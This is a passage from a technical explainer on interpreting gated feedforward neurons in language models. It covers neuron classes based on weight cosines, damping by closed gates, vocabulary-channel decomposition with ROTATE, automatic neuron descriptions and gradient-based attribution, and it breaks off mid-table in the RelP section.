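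The class does not depend on the third cosine, cos(g, u). If the vectors are exactly parallel or at right angles, the other two cosines already show whether g and u are parallel. In real neurons the angles are less exact, and the other two cosines may not show this. For example, if g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) and o = (0.71, 0.71), the output has a cosine of 0.71 with both reading vectors, which makes this an enrichment neuron even though g and u are at right angles. Gerstner and Schütze call such cases atypical. Most enrichment neurons are atypical, with 236 atypical and 24 typical ones in OLMo-7B.

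### Which classes occur in which layers

Gerstner and Schütze describe Llama-3.2-3B as representative of the 12 models. About 25% of its neurons are input manipulators, and the share rises to as much as 50% in layers 7 to 11 of 28. Over 80% of these input manipulators are conditional enrichment neurons. Late layers have fewer input manipulators, and many of those are proportional change or depletion neurons.

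The proportions vary a good deal between models. For OLMo-7B, the paper's counts work out as follows when atypical neurons are included in their class:

| Class | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
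| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

Input manipulators make up 45% of this model's neurons, nearly twice the share in Llama-3.2-3B. OLMo-1B has an unusually large number of conditional depletion neurons, which reach 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of 16. In Yi-6B, 68% of the neurons in the first layer are conditional enrichment neurons. The share drops to almost zero in the next layers, then rises to around 25% in layers 11 to 17 of 32.

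Despite these differences, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. The median of cos(u, o) is also positive in every model's early layers and negative in its last ones. The median result is firmer because it doesn't depend on the 0.5 threshold.

### How much depends on the threshold

A threshold of 0.5 is strict compared with random directions. Two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.016, so chance alone would produce practically no input manipulators. Real weight vectors may share some common directions, which would raise that figure, so a fairer baseline pairs each neuron's input vector with the output vector of a different neuron. Gerstner and colleagues use such mismatched pairs in a later paper, *Weakening neurons*, according to Oh and colleagues. That paper divides neurons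 into strengthening ones, which have a positive cos(u, o), and weakening ones, which have a negative cos(u, o), rather than emphasizing the six classes.

In another sense, a threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because at that cosine only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector. Few neurons come close to a cosine of 1. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that input manipulators mostly add something new but related to what they read, as when a neuron reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". That is a reasonable guess, but a moderate cosine doesn't show that the remaining three-quarters of the output is related in meaning to the input.

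There is also no natural gap at 0.5. If orthogonal output neurons were a separate kind, a plot of cos(u, o) against cos(g, o) should show a cluster around zero. Gerstner and Schütze found none. Many of the neurons they label as orthogonal output belong to the edges of a large cluster with moderately positive cos(u, o), and the threshold cuts through it. The six OLMo-7B neurons that they chose as examples illustrate the problem:

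| Neuron | Class | cos(u, o) | cos(g, o) | cos(g, u) | Token it can promote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | Enrichment | 0.706 | 0.505 | 0.529 | "review" |
| 28.9766 | Conditional enrichment | 0.598 | 0.412 | 0.476 | "well" |
| 31.9634 | Depletion | −0.854 | 0.722 | −0.716 | "again" |
| 29.10900 | Conditional depletion | −0.578 | −0.499 | 0.499 | "these" |
| 30.10972 | Proportional change | −0.418 | 0.581 | −0.454 | "when" |
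| 29.4180 | Orthogonal output | 0.067 | −0.406 | −0.027 | "there" |

The "review" neuron would become a conditional enrichment neuron at a threshold of 0.51, and the "these" neuron would become a depletion neuron at 0.49. The "well" neuron would be an enrichment neuron at 0.4 and an orthogonal output neuron at 0.6. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the line between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary. The class counts are best read as a rough summary of a continuous distribution.

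Folding the normalisation gains into g and u can also move neurons across the line in models that have such gains, as Llama does.

### Double checking

In most neurons, cos(g, u) is close to zero. This could mean that a typical neuron responds to a combination of two unrelated things. Gerstner and Schütze point out another possibility, which they call double checking, where the two vectors are at right angles but still detect the same concept.

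Suppose a concept has the direction (1, 1), and take g = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). The two reading vectors have nothing in common, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. For comparison, take a neuron whose gate and input vectors are both (1, 0). Their activations are:

| x | Both reading vectors (1, 0) | g = (1, 0), u = (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 3.52 | 3.52 |
| (2, 0) | 3.52 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 3.52 | −3.52 |
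| (−2, 2) | 0.48 | −0.48 |
| (−2, −2) | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If we ignore the small activations from a closed gate, the comparison neuron has a positive activation whenever the first coordinate is positive, which covers half the plane. The double-checking neuron has one only when both coordinates are positive, which covers a quarter. It can therefore pick out the concept more precisely, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest this may be why conditional neurons are so much more common than unconditional ones.

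However, the region is narrower only for positive activations. At (2, −2), the double-checking neuron's activation is as large as at (2, 2) but negative, so the neuron subtracts its output vector, which may sometimes be useful. For example, all three weight vectors of neuron 25.8607 in OLMo-7B relate to cities, and the opposite of its output vector seems to relate to places that aren't cities, such as villages, or to national governments. If the gate vector matches but the input vector doesn't, the neuron promotes these alternatives. Gerstner and Schütze note that "Paris" can mean the French government.

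It is unclear how common double checking is. Random vectors in a space this large are also nearly at right angles, so a small cos(g, u) is not evidence that both vectors detect the same concept. There are few examples, and some are weak. The "well" and "these" neurons each have reading vectors only about 60 degrees apart, so some overlap in what the two vectors detect is unsurprising. The "there" neuron is a better example because its reading vectors are almost exactly at right angles, yet both respond to signs that the text needs a place expression such as "here". It activates most strongly after "here or", where the next word is "there".

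### Most gates are closed most of the time

The class names describe what a neuron does when its gate is open. Using GLUScope's activation data for OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between cos(u, o) and how often a neuron's gate value is positive. They give no coefficient, but their published code computes it within a layer, with layer 15 as the example. Neurons that write along their input vector thus tend to have closed gates more often than neurons that write against it. Neuron 31.9634 fits this trend, with a cos(u, o) of −0.85 and a positive gate value on at least 67.7% of tokens.

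A neuron with a positive cos(u, o) subtracts a little of what it reads while its gate is closed. The conditional enrichment neuron in the first table did this when it contributed −0.54. The effect is small for one neuron, but a layer has thousands of neurons.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, measured the total effect in ten gated models. They call a neuron strengthening if the dot product of its input and output vectors, weighted by the normalisation gain, is positive, so even a very slight alignment counts. In the middle layers, 53% to 91% of neurons were strengthening, depending on the model, and 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token.

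They then removed the previous layer's contribution from the input of a feedforward layer and compared the layer's output with and without it. In all ten models, the layer wrote less in the direction of that contribution when the contribution was present, so the layer partly cancelled it. Neurons of the strengthening type accounted for 71% to 140% of this damping when their gates were closed. The figure can exceed 100% because neurons of the same type offset some of the damping when their gates are open.

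The gated layers damped their input in general, not just the previous layer's contribution. Averaged over all directions, a layer cancelled 15% to 46% of its input along a direction, although it amplified a fifth to a third of individual directions. Another gated model, gpt-oss-20b, did not damp the previous layer's contribution at all.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-0.5B supports the closed-gate explanation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued the model's training while gradually removing the negative part of Swish. The average cosine between the contributions of neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, whereas the same extra training with Swish unchanged left it at −0.170. Removing the negative part also raised the loss by 0.165, which is about 18% higher perplexity. The experiment shows that negative Swish values cause the cancellation, but it doesn't measure what the strengthening neurons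 contribute to predictions, because it changed every neuron's activation function.

A class label is a poor summary of a neuron's average effect, because a neuron that strengthens a direction when its gate is open may slightly weaken that direction on most tokens.

### The opposite pattern in ungated models

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) had earlier compared neurons' input and output vectors in GPT-2, whose feedforward layers have no gate. Besides analysing activations, the paper uses output vectors to identify roles such as prediction neurons, which promote a particular set of tokens, and suppression neurons, which suppress such a set. In GPT-2, neurons whose output vectors point against their input vectors occur mostly in the earlier layers, the reverse of the pattern in gated models. Gerstner and Schütze take this as a sign that gated models have a quite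 different internal structure.

More recent evidence confirms that opposition is common in ungated models. Oh and colleagues trained models with 405 million parameters and ungated GELU layers from three random starting points. For each neuron, they averaged the direction in the stream that most increases its activation and compared it with the output vector. The two pointed more than 90 degrees apart in 83.2% of neurons, up from half before training. Among the 16 most strongly coupled neurons in each layer, the share was 98.5%.

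When output vectors were swapped between neurons partway through training, they changed during further training to fit the input vectors they were now paired with, while the input vectors stayed as they were. So training actively maintains the relation between a neuron's input and output vectors.

The contrast with gated models may be smaller than the weights suggest, because opposite weights can have a similar average effect. In an ungated neuron, a stronger match with the input vector usually raises the activation, so an output vector opposed to the input vector damps the signal the neuron read. In a gated neuron with a closed gate, an output vector that points the same way as the input vector has this effect. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that closed strengthening neurons did most of the damping in gated models, while active neurons with opposed vectors did it in the ungated models that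 showed damping. These mechanisms don't explain the different order of the layers, and GPT-2 differs from Llama in more than its activation function.

### Whether early neurons enrich concepts and late ones sharpen predictions

Gerstner and Schütze propose that the layer pattern reflects stages in how a model processes text. Earlier research on factual recall had found that early layers add related information to the representation of a subject, such as facts about Ireland at the word "Ireland". Conditional enrichment neurons, which are most common in the early-middle layers, could add this information. Depletion neurons near the end could then remove information no longer needed to predict the next token, a stage that other researchers call residual sharpening.

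A few early neurons in OLMo-7B fit the first half of this proposal. Neuron 4.5772 responds to "Egypt" and promotes "ian", which would complete "Egyptian". Its three vectors all relate to Egypt. Neuron 4.10882 responds to "Italy", and its vectors relate to Italy and Rome. But Gerstner and Schütze picked these neurons unsystematically, in some cases because they responded strongly to a particular name, and describe most of the analysis as "quick and dirty". The examples therefore don't show that such neurons are typical of the model's 122,347 conditional enrichment neurons.

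The damping result makes the first half harder to accept as a description of whole layers. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that gated layers weaken the average direction in their input between about one-eighth and five-eighths of the way through each model, a range that includes the layers where conditional enrichment peaks in Llama-3.2-3B. Both findings can be true if a few neurons with open gates add specific information about Egypt while many closed ones slightly weaken everything. In that case, the number of conditional enrichment neurons in a layer is a poor measure of how much enrichment takes place there.

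Some evidence suggests that depletion neurons in the late layers act directly on predictions. Of the 243 typical depletion neurons in OLMo-7B, 124 either promote a particular set of tokens or promote one set and suppress another. By comparison, fewer than 1% of all the model's neurons have output vectors with a recognisable role of any kind. However, neurons with such roles and depletion neurons both occur mostly in the final layers, which could explain the overlap.

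The neurons in the late examples are not obviously sharpening. The "these" neuron promotes "these" when the stream points towards "today" or "nowadays" and away from "these", presumably because "these days" would also fit. This adds a candidate, whereas sharpening should remove unneeded information. The "again" neuron is likewise most interpretable when it strengthens "again".

Two conditional depletion neurons in the last layer change the model's confidence but hardly change the ranking of tokens. Their output vectors lie mostly in directions nearly orthogonal to the unembedding vectors. They change the length of the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation rescales it by a different amount, which changes how evenly the probabilities are spread. This could count as sharpening when it raises the model's confidence, but the same neurons can also lower it.

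The 2025 paper contains no ablations, though Gerstner and Schütze planned to use them to test both halves of the proposal. *Weakening neurons* claims in its subtitle that these neurons have "outsize influence", which cosines alone could not show. A direct test of the enrichment half would ablate the conditional enrichment neurons in the early-middle layers and check whether facts about Ireland still appear in the stream at the word "Ireland". A control would ablate the same number of other neurons from the same layers, matched for the size of their contributions, because removing a third of a layer could damage factual recall regardless of what those neurons do.

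## Reading the concepts stored in a neuron's weights

Comparing a neuron's three vectors with one another can show that the neuron writes more of what it reads, but not whether what it reads relates to Egypt or to verbs. Learning that requires comparing the vectors with something whose meaning is known. The easiest choice is the model's vocabulary, because each token's unembedding vector has as many entries as the residual stream.

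### From an output vector to token scores

Write e_t for the unembedding vector of token t, r for the residual stream after the last layer, and γ for the gains of the final normalisation. The logit of t is

logit_t = e_t·(γ ⊙ r) / rms(r)

The stream r is a sum that includes the neuron's contribution a_i o_i, so the neuron's share of the logit is

a_i × e_t·(γ ⊙ o_i) / rms(r)

This is the neuron's direct effect on token t. The factor e_t·(γ ⊙ o_i) is the vocabulary projection with the gains included.

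Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3, rms(r) is 6, and the projection is 0.4 for "ride" and −0.1 for "school". The neuron adds 0.2 to the logit of "ride" and subtracts 0.05 from the logit of "school". The gap between them grows by 0.25, which multiplies the odds of "ride" relative to "school" by 1.28. With an activation of −3, the neuron would divide the odds by 1.28.

Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neuron that adds 0.2 to the logit of "ride" and 0.3 to that of the average token makes "ride" less likely relative to most other tokens.

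### What the projection leaves out

The direct effect excludes what later layers do with the contribution. A neuron in an early layer might record that a noun is plural, and a later layer might use that to predict "are", so the early neuron's projection may not rank "are" highly.

The formula also treats rms(r) as fixed, although the neuron's contribution is part of r. Suppose a neuron has a projection of zero on every token but raises rms(r) from 6 to 7.5. A gap of 2 between two tokens' logits then shrinks to 1.6, and the odds between those tokens fall from 7.4 to 5.0. The confidence neurons in OLMo-7B's last layer work roughly this way, and a list of their top tokens would not show this effect.

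In early layers, the projection may not be a sensible comparison. The stream starts as the embedding of the current token and ends as a prediction of the next one, and many models use different vectors for the two. Gemma uses the same vectors for both, so comparing an early neuron with them makes sense, but Llama-3.1-8B uses separate ones. For this reason, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, ran their main experiments on layers 4 and 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it but on layers 18 and 22 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

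### The objection that neurons mix concepts

A list of tokens describes a neuron well only if the neuron does one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they do several. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity from superposition, which is one explanation for it. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that are almost at right angles.

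Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose "dog" gives two neurons the activations (1, 1) and "tax" gives them (1, −1). There is no superposition here, because there are only two concepts for two neurons and their directions are at right angles. But neuron 1 has the same activation for both concepts, so its activation doesn't distinguish them. Neuron 2's activation does, but if both concepts occur together and their activations add, it is zero, just as when neither occurs. Working out how much of each concept is present therefore takes both neurons. The objection is thus that a neuron may respond to several concepts and that reading even one of them may require other neurons too.

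The first part is well supported, although the number of concepts found per neuron depends on the method. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had language models list the conditions under which a neuron activates strongly and then group similar conditions. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Their first step deliberately keeps every plausible condition, which may raise the count. Other methods can undercount. For example, *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) reports several distinct concepts for a feature that earlier work had labelled monosemantic.

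Some neurons may seem to represent several concepts only because one word has several meanings. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and about rivers may only be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that shared word forms distort measures of superposition. In the 12-layer models it examines, fewer than 1% of feedforward neurons in any layer clearly distinguish between senses of a word.

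Another reply is that the patterns may have something in common that the observer has missed. Cammarata proposed in 2026 that much apparent polysemanticity arises from "recursive generalization across related patterns", according to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026). As a comment under the post on superposition illustrates, someone who had never heard of entropy might notice that a neuron responds both to warmer systems and to gases mixing, and conclude that it must be polysemantic.

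*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) allows for this by defining a concept as a reusable unit of information that need not have a natural human description. However, if the unifying concept can be anything, no set of patterns could count against the proposal. A fair test would be to write a broad description from some of a neuron's patterns and check whether it predicts the others. Until someone does this for many neurons, Cammarata's proposal is a reason to look harder at odd mixtures, but it doesn't show how many of them are one concept.

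A third reply is that neurons do mix concepts, but researchers can separate them. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that different concepts tend to activate a neuron by different amounts, with little overlap, so the size of an activation could indicate which concept is present.

None of these replies deals with concepts that are represented by several neurons together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) infers from weight statistics that the first quarter of feedforward layers uses much more superposition than the rest. Even a perfect description of one neuron captures only part of such a concept. The natural remedy is to study neurons in groups. This seems workable because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features.

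### Splitting one weight vector into channels

Avrahamy and colleagues try to separate a neuron's concepts using its weights alone. Their method, ROTATE, searches close to a weight vector for directions that each pick out a small set of tokens. They call these directions vocabulary channels.

The search relies on kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. For the vocabulary projection z of a vector, with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

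Kurt(z) = average over tokens of ((z_t − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

A bell curve has a kurtosis of zero. Suppose a vector represents one concept and gives 10 out of 10,000 tokens a score of 1 and the rest 0. Its kurtosis is about 995. A vector that combines ten such concepts, each with different tokens, gives 100 tokens a score of 1, and its kurtosis is about 95. Mixing concepts therefore tends to lower the kurtosis, so searching for vectors with high kurtosis might undo the mixing.

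As evidence, Avrahamy and colleagues used neurons that Hong and colleagues had identified in 2025 as each representing a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95% in OLMo-7B. But these neurons also have coherent vocabulary projections, so their high kurtosis is unsurprising. The comparison doesn't show that every high-kurtosis direction represents a concept, and some clearly don't. The search often settled on "glitch tokens", rare tokens with badly trained vectors of extreme length, until Avrahamy and colleagues excluded them.

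For a weight vector w, ROTATE looks for a channel v with the lowest value of

L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where z is now the projection of v. The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the rest penalises moving away from w. Take λ = 0.3, one of the values they tried, and suppose w itself has a kurtosis of 2, which gives a loss of −0.33. A direction with a kurtosis of 50 and a cosine of 0.4 with w has a loss of −0.58, so the method prefers it. With the same kurtosis but a cosine of zero, the loss would be −0.18.

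The method obtains v by applying a Householder reflection to w:

R = I − 2hhᵀ/|h|²

This matrix reflects w across the plane perpendicular to a vector h, which keeps the length of w the same. For example, h = (1, −1) turns w = (1, 0) into (0, 1). The vector h starts out random, and gradient descent then adjusts it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random h is nearly perpendicular to w, so the search starts close to w.

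With h = w − v, a single reflection takes w to v for any vector v of the same length, so it can reach every candidate even though it is not strictly a rotation. This explains why Avrahamy and colleagues gained nothing by combining two reflections into a true rotation.

Each run gives one channel, and repeated runs mostly find the same one. After each run, ROTATE therefore masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean. It sets their scores to zero in all later kurtosis calculations, so the next run has to find different tokens. In a test with 20 runs per gate vector, the channels accounted for 78% of the vector's length with masking and 19% without it. Masking also worked better than the more usual approach of subtracting each channel from the vector before the next run.

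The full method makes 50 runs per weight vector. The resulting channels reconstruct the vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and account for more than 70% of its length, so this split is only approximate, whereas the sum over neurons is exact. The channels are fairly stable across random starts. In a test on 50 gate vectors, matching channels from different starts had an average cosine similarity of 0.9.

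The channels' top tokens are also mostly different from the whole vector's. In 20 of Gemma's gate vectors, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the whole vector's projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the roughly 128,000 expected for tokens chosen at random. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that channels reveal tokens the ordinary projection misses. But if the same pattern holds for output vectors, a channel's tokens are not the ones the neuron directly promotes, because the direct effect depends on the whole vector. Showing that channels matter requires evidence from the neuron's behaviour.

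### Removing one channel

To test whether a channel causes a neuron to activate, Avrahamy and colleagues removed it from the gate vector. With v scaled to length 1, the new gate vector is

g_new = g − (g·v) v

For example, removing the direction v = (1, 0) from g = (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The gate value then falls from 6 to 0 on the input (2, 0) but stays at 8 on (0, 2).

From a sample of 2 million tokens, the 1,000 texts that activated each neuron most were each assigned to the channel that best matched the text's residual stream. Removing a channel brought the neuron's activation close to zero on the texts assigned to that channel and hardly changed it on texts assigned to other channels.

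Part of this result follows from the design, since removing the best-matching channel will usually lower the gate value. But removing one channel out of 50 almost closes the gate without affecting the other texts, which is more informative because it would not happen if every strong activation came from many channels at once.

An active neuron adds its whole output vector, with all its channels, so output vectors need a different test. Avrahamy and colleagues put the vector in place of a token at the model's input, after a prompt that encourages the model to repeat the last item. They counted how often the generated text contained the channel's top 50 tokens. Removing the channel cut this frequency by 87% to 90%, depending on the layer. Removing a different channel raised it by 14% to 24% on average, though with standard deviations of 55 to 60 points.

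These tests show that a channel's concept can be read out of the output vector and that removing the channel removes the concept. They are weaker evidence about what the neuron does in normal use, because the vector was added at the first layer instead of the neuron's own layer and was up to 400 times its usual size. Neither test measured how removing a channel changes the model's predictions on ordinary text.

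### How well channels describe a neuron

Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 random neurons from each of the four layers and made two measurements. For both, a language model first described each channel from its top tokens and some matching texts. These descriptions require data, although finding the channels does not.

Faithfulness is the share of channels whose description correctly predicts what activates the neuron. For each channel, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. The channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fit.

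Completeness measures how many of the neuron's strong activations the channels explain. Given a text that strongly activated the neuron, a language model picked from five descriptions, one of the neuron's best-matching channel and four of channels from other neurons. The score is how often it picked correctly, and random guessing would score 0.20.

For comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues chose the 15 SAE features most aligned with each gate vector and described them in two ways. The table gives the better of the two SAE scores.

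| Model and layer | Faithfulness, ROTATE | Faithfulness, SAE | Faithfulness, random | Completeness, ROTATE | Completeness, SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE did better in every comparison, with faithfulness scores of 0.46 to 0.71, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 across the two SAE versions. This doesn't show that SAEs are worse in general. They are trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to divide up a neuron's weights, and a set of 15 features is less likely than a set of 50 channels to include a good match for a text. In Gemma, more than half of the channel descriptions still failed the faithfulness test.

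Results in other layers fit the concern about early layers, at least for Llama. Faithfulness was about 0.50 in both layer 4 and layer 8, and completeness was 0.41 in layer 4 and 0.36 in layer 8, all well below layer 18. In Gemma, faithfulness stayed between 0.43 and 0.47 in all five layers tested, from layer 2 to layer 24. Completeness varied more and was lowest in layer 24, at 0.37. Gemma's shared embedding vectors may explain why its early layers are not clearly worse.

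ROTATE can only find concepts that correspond to tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues acknowledge that it misses functions such as adjusting confidence or tracking a token's position, which operate in directions unrelated to the vocabulary.

### A neuron that does different things with each sign

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma shows how channels can reveal more than a single list of tokens. Its activation is positive on code and formal text about minus signs and comparisons, and negative on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817".

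| | Minus signs and comparisons | "It wasn't until 1817" |
|---|---|---|
| Gate channel that matches | "negative" | "until" |
| Input channel involved | "negative", "positive" | "until" |
| Input value | 1.76 | −2.25 |
| Activation | 2.76 | −4.53 |
| Tokens promoted through output channels | "negative", dashes, closing brackets | "wasn't", "until", "wait" |

The gate is open in both cases, so the sign of the input value determines the sign of the activation. Avrahamy and colleagues predict the tokens in the last row using the skewness of each output channel's projection, which shows whether its extreme scores are mostly high or mostly low. A positive activation promotes the tokens with extreme high scores, while a negative one reverses the output vector and so promotes those with extreme low scores.

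Avrahamy and colleagues describe these as two distinct functions. But minus signs and "wasn't until" both involve negation, so Cammarata's proposal would suggest looking for one broader function. Examining the channels makes this question easier to see, but can't establish whether there is one function or two.

### Automatic descriptions of every neuron

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, an AI research organisation, described neurons from the texts that activate them rather than from their weights. They covered all 458,752 feedforward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. Separate descriptions can show how the two signs are related. For example, one neuron had positive activations on texts about the east coast and the eastern Sierra, and negative ones on texts about the Pacific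 Northwest.

For each sign of each neuron, the procedure has four steps:

1. Find the text excerpts with the strongest activations in a large collection of chats and web pages.
2. Show 10 to 20 of them to an explainer, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini, and have it write 25 candidate descriptions.
3. Give each candidate to a simulator, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of 25 new excerpts. Twenty of these are strongly activating and five are random.
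4. Keep the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

Candidates for the same neuron can have very different correlations. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" had a correlation of 0.01, while a candidate listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" had a correlation of 0.86.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and those by the best of four human experts scored 0.55. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25, so part of the difference may come from more attempts. The simulator had also been trained on automatic descriptions. With a simulator that had not, the automatic descriptions scored 0.38 and the expert's scored 0.34. The whole database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

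Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose, so the earliest layers, where *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* infers the most superposition, were not the hardest to describe. Liu and colleagues tested four layers of Llama-3.1-8B and found a similar low point at layer 10. They had a language model repeatedly revise each description based on its score, which raised scores by about 0.05 to 0.10 across their three models.

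Choi and colleagues' scoring mostly uses excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, so a high score is weak evidence about weaker activations. They also found neurons with "bible" in their descriptions that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They suggest superposition as a possible cause.

Avrahamy and colleagues compared these descriptions with their own on 150 random neurons from layers 12, 18 and 22. To describe a neuron, they had a language model summarise the first 25 channels of its gate vector and of its input vector in at most 50 words. A second model was given a text that activated the neuron and judged which description explained it better. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a description won only if the model chose it both times.

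ROTATE's descriptions won most often on moderately strong activations, with 63% to 69% of comparisons on those ranked 100 to 500. One would expect weights to help here, because Choi and colleagues' explainer was given only the strongest examples. When Avrahamy and colleagues gave a language model both the strongest examples and the top tokens of the gate and input vectors, its descriptions nearly tied with ROTATE's on the 100 strongest activations.

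However, the judge's instructions favoured long lists, because a description was supposed to win if any one of its themes fit the text, with no penalty for the rest. For neuron 496 in layer 12, ROTATE's description names about ten themes, from workplace interactions to login screens and female names, and it beat Choi and colleagues' "proper nouns; context indicating inquiry or explanation". Such a list is more likely to contain something that fits, but it is a poor guide to when the neuron will activate.

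ROTATE's descriptions can also omit an obvious theme. Neuron 2241 in layer 18 responds to a text about the English prose poem. Choi and colleagues' description mentions poetic forms, while ROTATE's lists code snippets, compound words and fragments of Slavic languages. A fairer comparison would give both descriptions to the same simulator and include plenty of random and weakly activating text, so that unnecessary themes in a description lower its score.

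## Tracing predictions to neurons in verb agreement and a question about state capitals

A description of what activates a neuron does not show whether the neuron matters for a particular prediction. Ablating the neuron can show this, but Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 feedforward neurons, and testing them all this way would take a separate run of the model for each neuron at each token position. Attribution scores use gradients to estimate all these effects at once. For feedforward neurons, the scores follow directly from writing the layer output as a sum of neuron contributions.

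### From contributions to attribution scores

Let m be a number that depends on the model's output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Let y be a feedforward layer's output at one token position, and let ∇m be the gradient of m with respect to y. Each entry of ∇m is the rate at which m changes as one coordinate of y increases, including effects through later layers.

Since y = Σ_i a_i o_i, raising a_i by a small amount δ adds δo_i to the layer output. The gradient of m with respect to the activation is therefore ∇m·o_i. Multiplying it by the activation gives

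a_i × ∂m/∂a_i = ∇m·(a_i o_i)

The left side is the usual attribution score. The right side is the dot product of the output gradient with the neuron's contribution. Adding up the scores of all the neurons gives

Σ_i a_i × ∂m/∂a_i = ∇m·FF(x)

which is the same kind of score for the layer as a whole. It is a first-order score, meaning that it treats m as if it changed along a straight line. The neurons' scores divide this total among them with nothing left over.

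If ∇m is (0.5, 1) for the three-neuron layer from the first section, the three neurons' contributions have scores of 0.88, −1.46 and −0.40, which sum to −0.98. The layer output, (1.493, −1.731), also has a score of −0.98.

If we hold the final normalisation's divisor fixed, ∇m in the last layer is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, adjusted for the gains and divided by rms(r). The attribution score is then the direct effect from the previous section. In earlier layers, ∇m also includes the response of later layers, so it differs from one text to the next.

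A researcher with a matched pair of texts can replace a_i with a_i − a_i′, where a_i′ is the activation on the other text. The score then estimates the effect of the difference between the texts, such as "parents" in place of "parent".

### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient describes only small changes. Suppose m rises one-for-one with a neuron's activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. At an activation of 3, the gradient and the score are both zero, but zeroing the neuron would lower m by 1.

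Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient over the whole path from a baseline to the actual activation:

IG_i = (a_i − a_i′) × average of ∂m/∂a_i between a_i′ and a_i

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 3. The gradient is 1 on the first third and 0 on the rest, so the average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, the correct value. A computer can only sample the path. With ten evenly spaced points, three have a gradient of 1, so the score is 3 × 3/10 = 0.9. Each point needs its own backward pass, the computation that produces gradients.

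There are several versions for internal activations. One moves the model's input embeddings from one text to the other, which changes the activations in turn. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora and colleagues instead move the activations themselves, using ten points.

### RelP and the half rule

RelP, short for relevance patching, needs only one backward pass because it changes how the gradient is computed. The model runs forward as usual. On the way back, RelP treats three quantities as constants, fixed at the values they had on this text:

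- the divisor rms(r) in each normalisation step;
- the attention weights, which determine how much each attention head takes from each earlier position;
- the sigmoid factor inside Swish.

Swish(z) equals z times the sigmoid of z. If s is the sigmoid of the gate value, a neuron's activation is

a_i = s (g_i·x)(u_i·x)

With s frozen, the activation is a product of two numbers, each linear in x. Neuron 1 of the example has a gate value of 2 and an input value of 1. The sigmoid of 2 is 0.881, so the activation is 0.881 × 2 × 1 = 1.762.

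To trace the activation further back, we multiply the gate value and the input value by their respective gradients. The gate value is 2 and its gradient is 0.881 × 1 = 0.881, so their product is 1.762. The input value is 1 and its gradient is 0.881 × 2 = 1.762, so their product is also 1.762. The two products sum to 3.523, twice the activation.

| | Ordinary gradient | Sigmoid frozen | Frozen and halved |
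|---|---|---|---|
| Through the gate value | 2.182 | 1.762 | 0.881 |
| Through the input value | 1.762 | 1.762 | 0.881 |
| Total (before rounding) | 3.943 | 3.523 | 1.762 |

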